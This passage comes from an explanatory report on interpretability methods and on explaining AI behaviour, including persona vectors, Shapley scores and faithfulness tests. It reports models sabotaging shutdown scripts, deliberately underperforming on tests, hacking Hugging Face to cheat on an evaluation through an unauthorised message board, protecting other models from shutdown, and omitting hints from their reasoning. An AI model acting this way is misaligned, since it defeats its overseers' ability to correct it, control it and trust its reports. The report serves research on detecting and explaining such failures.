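2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 questions that might elicit bad behaviour, and picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased a lot.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether this made it misaligned. This is called steering.
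4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and looked at the texts that activated them.

The strongest feature was named "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. It was active in every misaligned model examined.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned to represent unpleasant characters from its training text. Training on bad advice makes the model more like such a character in general, including when it answers questions about money or politics. This also explains why the damage was easy to undo. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

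A model may learn to be a bad character, rather than just to write bad code, because the broad change is easier to learn, according to research summarised in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). Strengthening the persona reduces the training error faster than learning the narrow habit separately.

### Testing the persona explanation

Wang and colleagues developed this account after the surprising results were known, so it might fit only those results. Later experiments make that less likely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models and found that harmful training strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.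 The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

There is also evidence that separately trained models change in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads in models trained on different kinds of harmful advice, and three of the top five heads were in the same locations in every model.

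Anyone who searches a misaligned model for differences will find some, and may mistake a side effect for the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by identifying the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares its results with those for random directions. Its explanation comes closer to Hempel's standard because it starts from something researchers could have measured before the harmful training.

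The account is less useful for predicting when misalignment won't appear. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on bad answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. The claim that training strengthens a bad persona doesn't obviously predict these differences, which a developer would want to know about beforehand.

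### Checking training data before using it

If persona directions cause these changes, developers may be able to spot dangerous training data before training on it. Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025 using persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait, prompt it again to suppress the trait, and subtract one set of average activations from the other:

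v = (average activations when showing the trait) − (average activations when suppressing it)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes how developers can then use the vector to check data. They compare the activations for a training example with those the original model would normally have, and measure the difference along the vector. In simplified form:

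projection difference = (a_example − a_model) · v

Here v has length 1. Suppose there are only two units and the vector for malice is (0.6, 0.8). The training example's answer gives activations of (4, 3), and the model's own answer to the same question gives (1, 0.5). The difference is (3, 2.5), and its projection is 3 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 3.8. A large positive projection suggests that training on this example would push the model towards malice. A projection near zero means that the example shows about as much malice as the model's own answer.

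This is a true forecast, because developers make it before the changed model exists. *Where is the Mind?* describes the vectors as predicting the personality shifts that narrow training produces, and as catching harmful examples that filters based on language models miss. That could be useful for insecure code, which looks to a reader like a programming mistake because nothing in the text seems malicious.

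Someone still has to name the traits in advance, but a developer can check every dataset against a long standard list of traits, which is much easier than guessing which dataset will cause which problem. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar check for models still in training. In their experiments, the toxic persona feature sometimes signalled that a training procedure was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers did.

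### Predicting one particular failure

A forecast that a model will become more malicious is little help in predicting which answer will go wrong. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) predicted a specific failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

One study examined how a language model decides where to end a line in text with a fixed width. The model receives tokens without being told their lengths, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the length of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. In one example, the lines were about 50 characters long. The word "tin" would have fitted, bringing the last line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would have brought it to 51, so the model correctly started a new line.

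The researchers found attention heads that help with the counting by attending from one line break to the previous one. They then examined other kinds of text and found that, in records of changes to computer code, the same heads also attended to "@@", which marks a place where counting might sensibly restart. This suggested that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count.

As expected, when the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads gave weight to "@@" and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. The researchers also tried 180 other pairs of characters to check whether almost any nonsense would have this effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that lowered it sharply also came mostly from computer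 code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more.

This is a good example of what Lee and colleagues want from interpretability. They argue that researchers should study a model on ordinary inputs and use what they learn to write test cases likely to break it. A tester could have found the "@@" problem by trying enough character pairs, but would have needed some reason to try them.

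Gurnee and colleagues also warn that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and may not extend to concepts that are harder to measure than the length of a line. They first tried probes and swaps without looking at features, and made almost no progress because they didn't know which quantities the model represented. They also chose a task that the model does very well, since such tasks tend to have clearer mechanisms, but a developer worried about safety can't choose problems on that basis.

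### A public contest

Each of these research teams chose its own tasks, so it is hard to tell how well the methods would do on problems chosen by someone else. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition that should help. It uses mathematics olympiad problems and models that did well in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems.

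Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. They predict whether the model will still be right after the change. For instance, one problem asks for a length in a triangle, and the organisers can generate any number of versions by altering the sides. The model counts as fragile if it fails on most of the versions.

Of the 180 problems, 150 are for developing methods and 30 are for the final test. With at least eight models, that makes roughly 1,200 cases for development and 240 for the test. Half the problems have never appeared on the internet, so the models can't have memorised their answers.

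The organisers tried two simple methods on one 8-billion-weight model. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A method based on signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe may be little better than chance. Neither method uses a causal account of how the model solves the problem.

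The organisers have scheduled a workshop on the results for 11 or 12 December 2026. A good winning score won't necessarily show that understanding mechanisms helps, because the rules also let entrants use the model's output probabilities and other signals that require no such understanding.

### From test questions to agents

None of these experiments predicted what an AI agent would do over a long task. An agent that manages a company's servers may take hundreds of steps, and each action changes what it sees next. If researchers could forecast each step correctly 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would forecast all the steps of a 20-step task correctly only 36% of the time (0.95^20). They might not need to predict every step, just as people can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting every move, but they would need to predict the steps that matter, such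 as deleting a backup.

An agent's task can also change. Huang and colleagues altered the currency or the wording but kept the task the same, so they knew that the old mechanism was still the right one to check. When an agent moves from fixing a program to negotiating with a supplier, there may be no old mechanism to check. Results on the exam questions suggest that the method would then help little, because its advantage nearly disappeared when researchers understood only the format of the task.

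The lesson from the bracket models is harder to apply to larger models. Li and colleagues expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models. They wrote down both of their rules before training, and they expect meaningful patterns to be harder to recognise when nobody knows which rules a model might have learned.

Persona vectors look like the best candidate for predicting how agents will behave, because a trait such as malice could affect many tasks, and developers don't need a separate mechanism for each. The evidence for them still comes mostly from conversations. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 questions, and their models that cheated on programming tasks showed few signs of misalignment on those questions, even though they had become more deceptive.

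## Explanations computed after an output or an incident

Most explanations of AI behaviour are produced after the fact, for example after a bank has refused an applicant or an agent has deleted the wrong files. The outcome is known by then, so fitting it doesn't count in an explanation's favour. By Woodward's standard, an explanation should show what would have happened if something had been different.

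### Dividing a loan decision between two features

Shapley values are among the most popular scores for explaining a single output. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised them in machine learning with a method called SHAP, which treats the input features as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

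Suppose a bank's model uses income and postcode to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. One applicant earns £30,000 and lives on the north side of town. The bank picks a reference applicant, who earns £20,000 and lives on the south side, and runs the model on every combination of the two applicants' incomes and postcodes.

| Details taken from the applicant | Income | Postcode | Model's output |
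|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £20,000 | South | 0.2 |
| Income | £30,000 | South | 0.5 |
| Postcode | £20,000 | North | 0.6 |
| Both | £30,000 | North | 0.7 |

The applicant's income adds 0.3 to the output if we put it in first, but only 0.1 if the postcode is already there. Shapley's solution is to average over every order in which the features could go in:

income = ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.2

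postcode = ½ × (0.6 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.3

The two scores add up to 0.5, which is exactly the gap between the applicant and the reference. For n features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the reference applicant. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S are added before feature i, so with two features it is always ½. An exact calculation for 30 features needs over a billion outputs, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. It also usually averages over many reference applicants, because the scores depend heavily on which reference is chosen. If the reference applicant had also earned £30,000,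 income would have scored zero.

### Why the scores cannot tell an applicant to earn more

A score of 0.2 for income does not show that a raise would help, though an applicant may reasonably read it that way. The calculation included no income above £30,000, so two models that match on everything in the table above could still produce different results after a raise.

| Income of an applicant on the north side | Model A | Model B |
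|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £30,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| £40,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Model B might have learned its odd rule from a few high earners on the north side who borrowed too much and defaulted. Income has a score of 0.2 and postcode a score of 0.3 under both models, although a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

The score is also a poor guide to a pay cut. If the applicant's income fell to £20,000 and they stayed at the same address, the output would drop by 0.1, half of what the score suggests. The effects of income and postcode partly overlap in this model, and the Shapley formula splits the overlap between them. Some methods deal with this by scoring pairs of features, though pair scores still wouldn't help predict the effect of the raise. Sun gives the example of a model that checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a piece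 of evidence. A list of important words may include "Rodney", but it won't show that the name matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. A score for the pair could show this.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) turned this problem into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered methods with two properties:

- The scores add up to the gap between the model's output and the reference output.
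- If one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, these scores can be no better than guessing for some questions about what would happen if a feature changed. In the loan example, someone who sees only the scores has to give the same answer for both models, so if they say a raise would help, they will be right about model A and wrong about model B.

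The theorem doesn't cover every case. If the bank knew that its model was a simple weighted sum, a positive score for an above-average income would be good evidence that more income helps. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of methods, based on how far an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced it.

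The bank could also just enter £40,000 and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of deciding what to find out and then running the model on inputs that would show it. The applicant can't do this, because only the bank can run the model.

### Maps that survive a scrambled model

Researchers often show scores for images as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so a map of what it had relied on should have changed completely. Maps from some methods did change, but maps from others, including the popular guided backpropagation, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which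 traces outlines without using the classifier. People had probably found these maps convincing because a bird's outline seems like a good reason to classify an image as a bird.

Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that this test can be unfair to some methods. Scrambling only the upper layers leaves much of the activity in the lower layers intact, so even a faithful map might keep some of its structure. The test is still useful as a warning, but it may not rank methods correctly. Researchers have since found similar false positives in methods that study a model's internals.

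Popular methods also often give conflicting explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that methods differed on which features mattered most and sometimes on whether a feature counted for or against the output. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work, and many resolved them by choosing the method they preferred.

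Explanation methods can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. For model B, the Shapley score for income is positive because the applicant earns more than the reference. A method that measures the effect of a small raise could give income a negative score, because the model's output falls as income rises above £30,000. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in 2022 that many popular methods can be understood as fitting a simple model around one input, and that they differ in how wide an area around the input they cover and how they measure the fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this idea further and recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer before they compute it. An engineer can follow this advice easily enough, but it offers less protection to a refused applicant, since the bank could choose the question that makes its decision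 look best.

### Explanations that a developer can rig

SHAP works by running a model on made-up inputs, such as a £20,000 earner with somebody else's postcode. LIME also does this, then fits a simple model to the outputs near one input. Many of the made-up inputs look nothing like real people's data, and a dishonest developer can exploit the difference. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a model that judged real people only by their race but switched to an irrelevant feature when an input looked made up. The explanations then often pointed to the irrelevant feature, and race no longer ranked first.

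Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone can manipulate an explanation without changing the model. They made slight changes to an image that left the classifier's output the same but turned the saliency map into a picture of their choice. One map displayed text saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

In 2023, Carmichael and Scheirer proposed countering the made-up-input trick by testing whether a model treats made-up inputs differently from real ones. This helps if the auditor can query the model freely. Bordt and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a company can find a flattering explanation without faking anything. When the company and a person it has refused want different things, the company usually chooses the model, the explanation method and the reference.

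### Models that people can read

A bank that took Rudin's advice and used a scorecard would not need any of these methods. If the scorecard awarded ten points for every £10,000 of income up to £50,000, an applicant could see exactly how a raise would change their score. Rudin admits that good scorecards take more computing and expertise to build. They are also harder to sell, because anyone can copy a short formula.

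Madsen and colleagues tried to bring some of this to language models with Steerling-8B. They built it around their own list of concepts because no existing list was big enough. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained another model to label text with these concepts and ran it on over a trillion tokens.

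In Steerling-8B, a transformer first computes how active each concept is. Each active concept then raises or lowers the score of every possible next token, and the model adds up the contributions. Suppose "Paris" gets a score of 5, with 3 from a concept for France, 1.2 from one for capital cities and 0.8 from a part without labels. If a user switches off the France concept at this point, the score falls to 2. The explanation is exact because the model uses this sum to compute its output.

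The design also reduces the problem with made-up inputs. Deleting a word from a sentence to measure the word's importance normally gives a language model an input unlike anything in its training. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word gives it a kind of input it was trained on.

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made models slightly worse, but the penalty stayed about the same as the models grew. The layer takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and the researchers estimate that it would take up less than 1% in the largest models. They also report that more of the predictions go through the labelled concepts in larger models, which is encouraging.

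The other drawbacks are harder to measure. Someone has to label an enormous amount of text, and the transformer that activates the concepts is as hard to interpret as any other. A user can learn that the France concept led to "Paris" without learning why the model activated that concept. Unlike a scorecard, Steerling-8B has this hidden stage, so it meets Rudin's standard only for the last step of its computation.

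### Why models disabled a shutdown script

After an incident, people usually want to know why a system took a particular action, and they often get a story, such as that the agent misunderstood its instructions or was trying to survive. AI researchers can often test such a story by closely recreating the situation, running the same model in it many times and changing one thing. Plane crash investigators can't fly the same plane into the same storm again with one part replaced.

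A dispute about shutdowns is an example of this. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* in July 2025. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

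Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its problems. The researchers then tried clearer instructions, which reduced the sabotage but didn't end it. Codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it whether or not the problems were finished.

The models' own explanations were not much help. In some, the stated reason for ignoring the instruction was that it came from the user, whose instructions rank below the developer's. Palisade tested this by moving the instruction into the system prompt, where developers put their instructions. The models then resisted more, although they should have resisted less if the explanation were true.

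Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the same behaviour in the Gemini 2.5 Pro study described earlier. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives results for five versions of the test, each run 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow it | 84% |
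| Told that allowing it comes before everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

These figures look worse for Gemini than Palisade's do, partly because DeepMind used a stricter measure. It counted a run as a failure if the model did anything other than carry on to the shutdown, even if it only looked around the file system first. The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in all 500 runs for each version.

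Readers of the DeepMind study argued about whether the original instructions were ambiguous. One asked whether a student told to let someone take their pen during a maths quiz would try to hide it. A researcher on the team replied that the model seemed to think it was in something more like an escape room, where an announcement that the game will end early might be part of the puzzle. The team had some evidence for this. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

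### Three explanations and what they predict

Palisade and its critics were considering at least three explanations, which make different predictions about the reruns.

| Explanation | Instructions clearly put the shutdown first | Shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were ambiguous | Resistance stops | No resistance |
| Training taught the model to put tasks before instructions | Resistance may continue | No resistance |
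| The model wants to survive | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue |

The last version of DeepMind's experiment is strong evidence against a powerful survival drive, because all three models allowed the shutdown every time once they had finished their work. But it can't distinguish between two other explanations, ambiguous instructions and a learned habit of finishing tasks, since both predict this result. The clearer instructions could distinguish them, and the results with those instructions differ between models.

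Palisade still found resistance to shutdown under its strictest wording, which told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance by xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% of runs to 97%. Palisade's researchers said that ambiguous instructions and self-preservation could not fully explain the resistance. They thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks and may accidentally train it to give instructions less weight.

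DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup, where they worked less well than DeepMind's instructions. One possible reason is that DeepMind's instructions also told the model to keep requesting the next problem, which made clear exactly which action would count as complying. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, tested DeepMind-style instructions on o4-mini in Palisade's setup. Resistance fell from about 15% of 100 runs to none.

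Ambiguity explains most of the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini in this test. It is a poor explanation for Grok 4, because it is hard to see what was still ambiguous about the strictest wording. Neither DeepMind nor the BlueDot participant tested that model. Palisade's explanation fits Grok 4 better, but nobody in this dispute tested that explanation directly by training similar models with different rewards and comparing them.

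A weak preference for survival is also possible. When Palisade told models they would never run again after the shutdown, all the models it tested resisted substantially more. Palisade's researchers suspected the models had recognised the threat as fiction. A similar threat from DeepMind had no effect, but only after the instructions had made the priorities clear. DeepMind's team concluded that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a weak preference.

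### How a rerun can mislead

A rerun tests an explanation only if the researcher has changed what they meant to change. Aditya and Gerson investigated several cases of suspicious behaviour in 2026 and describe how this can go wrong. They gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, an arithmetic test and a document saying that developers would erase its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 50%. R1 deliberately did badly in about 60% of runs. This looked like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score.

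To test this, they added a sentence explaining that the goal was to measure R1's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, so confusion seemed to explain less than half of the behaviour. But its reasoning took the sentence into account and explained it away. Gerson and Aditya's account of how to design such tests describes a more careful change, which removed a confusing phrase and made it clear that the section about consequences was not meant for the model. This reduced underperformance from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to zero in o3, though the o3 evidence is weaker because OpenAI doesn't publish that model's full reasoning. Researchers who had run similar tests still doubt that confusion fully explains o3's behaviour.

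When a behaviour has several causes, some can also hide the effects of others. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that a government agency in Myanmar was using its product to watch ethnic minorities, and the model exposed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files reduced the figure to 35%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it did once several other causes were removed. A researcher who tested only the country would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter.

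Investigators have no verified answer to check their explanations against in cases like these. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of investigation, therefore relies on independent experiments that point to the same cause. This standard is sensible, but experiments can also agree because they share a flaw.

Looking inside a model doesn't yet remove the need to rerun it with an edited prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that looks for odd behaviour in a model, proposes a cause and tests it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's open model Gemma made a coding mistake, apparently because of misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better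 with tools for reading the model's activations than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one had led to the other. Most of these behaviours were simple, and the tools may do better on deliberate deception. For now, the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

### From diagnosis to the next surprise

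A diagnosis that holds up in reruns is often enough to repair the fault. DeepMind's team needed only a few extra lines of instructions, while if Palisade's explanation is right, the repair would require changes to training, which users can't make. The diagnosis also affects who is responsible. A customer whose vague instructions caused the damage may share the blame, but the developer is to blame if training taught the model to ignore clear instructions.

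Developers have an interest in how an incident is explained, so outsiders may need access to the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by three outside researchers, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that its agents had coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI could redact their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

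A record of what the agents did may still leave their reasons unclear. The agents had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes rerunning that test to find out whether the model knew that OpenAI would object. Researchers could tell the model that OpenAI staff were watching closely. If it then attacked less often, it probably knew that it was doing something wrong. Only OpenAI, or someone with the same access to the model, could run this experiment.

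None of this puts a limit on what the system might do next. By the 3/n rule, DeepMind's 1,000 successful runs suggest a failure rate below about 0.3% for that prompt in that setup. They don't bound the rate for a different prompt, and the team says that resistance could easily return in a modified version of the test. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

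One critic of the DeepMind study went further and argued that the clearer instructions had treated only a symptom. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, but so are many other things that people don't want AI systems to do, and an instruction about shutdowns would not prevent those. A member of the team replied that the extra instructions were meant to identify the cause in this one setting, and agreed that they were not a general cure.

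In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an example of the critic's worry from University of California research, in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty or avoiding harm to others, but had not settled on a cause. A developer who had read the 2025 studies and told a model to prioritise allowing its own shutdown would have had little reason to expect it to protect other models.

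## Explanations that models give of themselves

The quickest way to get an explanation of a language model's behaviour is to ask the model. It will nearly always give a fluent answer, but the answer may not be true. Some of the models Palisade tested said they ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user, but they resisted more when it came from the developer. Not all such answers are worthless, and researchers can test them by changing something about a case and checking whether the model then behaves as its explanation implies.

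### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, unlike an explanation that the model writes afterwards. Sun treats the two as different forms of explanation with different strengths and weaknesses.

A model writes an explanation after its answer the same way it writes anything else, one token at a time, and its training has mostly rewarded text that people write or like. Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, some features worked out roughly how large the sum was, others worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and adding the tens, which is how textbooks explain addition but not what the model had done. The activations from the sum were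 still available while it wrote the explanation, so an accurate account may have been possible, but ordinary training does little to make a model use those activations to explain its answers.

A chain of thought is more likely to be accurate because the model can use it as scratch paper. It can write down a subtotal in step two and use it in step three. But the model may also compute an answer in its activations first and then write reasoning that leads to it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and others at Anthropic tested for this by cutting chains of thought short, or inserting mistakes, and checking whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

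Even reasoning that does affect the answer can leave out what shaped it. Suppose the bank's language model refuses the nurse after writing two paragraphs about how insecure shift work is. Deleting those paragraphs might well change the decision. But if the model wrote them only because of the nurse's postcode, and would have praised the same job in an applicant from the north side of town, readers will still be wrong about why it refused.

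### Hints that models use and don't mention

In the best-known tests, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models then picked (A) more often on new questions. This and a similar trick cut accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' chains of thought gave other reasons for the wrong answers. Of the 426 explanations of biased answers that the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias.

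Those models reasoned in writing only when someone prompted them to. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they calculated:

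disclosure rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions using the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, after a correction for switches that would have happened by chance. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. In another experiment, a model was rewarded during training for giving wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to take the hint on over 99% of questions, but in five of the six training settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

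These poor rates come from hints that a model can use without any intermediate reasoning. Later in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints that models had to reason through before they could use them, and the models nearly always showed that reasoning. Reading a chain of thought therefore seems much more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple bias.

Hint tests have also become less informative because newer models follow the hints less often, which leaves fewer cases for testing whether a model discloses that it used one. Anthropic acknowledged in its autumn 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

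### Giving the explanation to an observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed a test that doesn't require fooling the model. They reasoned that a faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the model's decision in a similar case:

1. A model reads a description of, say, a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. The researchers varied at random whether the explanation came before or after the decision.
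2. The researchers find another real patient in the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure.
3. An observer sees the first patient, the model's decision and the second patient, and predicts what the model will decide about the second. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers run the model on the second patient and check both predictions.

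They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Besides heart disease, the datasets covered diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, the results of a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas about car accidents. They mostly used real records because invented variants can be nonsensical. When they tried an earlier method on the breast cancer data, it produced patients whose medical details contradicted each other.

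The observers were five language models, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. (People may react differently to a written rationale.) The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, then:

NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

A score of 0.30 means that the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93 would score 0.30, because an observer who is already right 90% of the time has only 10 percentage points left to gain. A score of 1 means that the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and 0 means that they didn't help. If accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.61, the score would be −0.30, and the observer would have done better to ignore the explanations.

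All 18 models had positive scores overall, from 11.0% to 36.5%. These five include the lowest and the highest:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

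Very small models explained themselves badly, but above a modest size there was no clear trend between a model's size and the quality of its explanations. An open model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also gave observers the full chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. The chain of thought helped less, although it was more than five times as long (722 words on average, against 135). One likely reason is that the researchers had asked for the important factors in the explanation but not in the chain of thought, so observers reading the chain of thought had to pick them out.

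Stronger observers gained less from the explanations. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five, went from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, went from 79.4% to 84.2%. By the same formula, the explanations removed about 34% of Qwen3-32B's errors and 23% of Gemini 3 Flash's. A capable observer can apparently work out part of what an explanation contains from the case and the decision alone.

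Explanations could not have removed every error, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have scored 77.8%. Its explanations scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had some other cause.

### How much a model knows about itself

Almost any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's decisions, whoever wrote it. Without explanations, the observers predicted changes too often. When a model's decision had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B, as an observer, wrongly predicted a different one 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 20%. A general reminder of what matters in heart disease might have produced some of that reduction.

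To find out, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had made the same decision but belonged to another family. They used the three best models from each family, or both models if a family had only two.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
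| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped observers predict its answers better than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude stressed low pay, a junior job, age and education. When given an employee with more education and longer tenure, the two models disagreed. All five observers predicted a model's answer correctly when they had that model's explanation and incorrectly when they had the other's.

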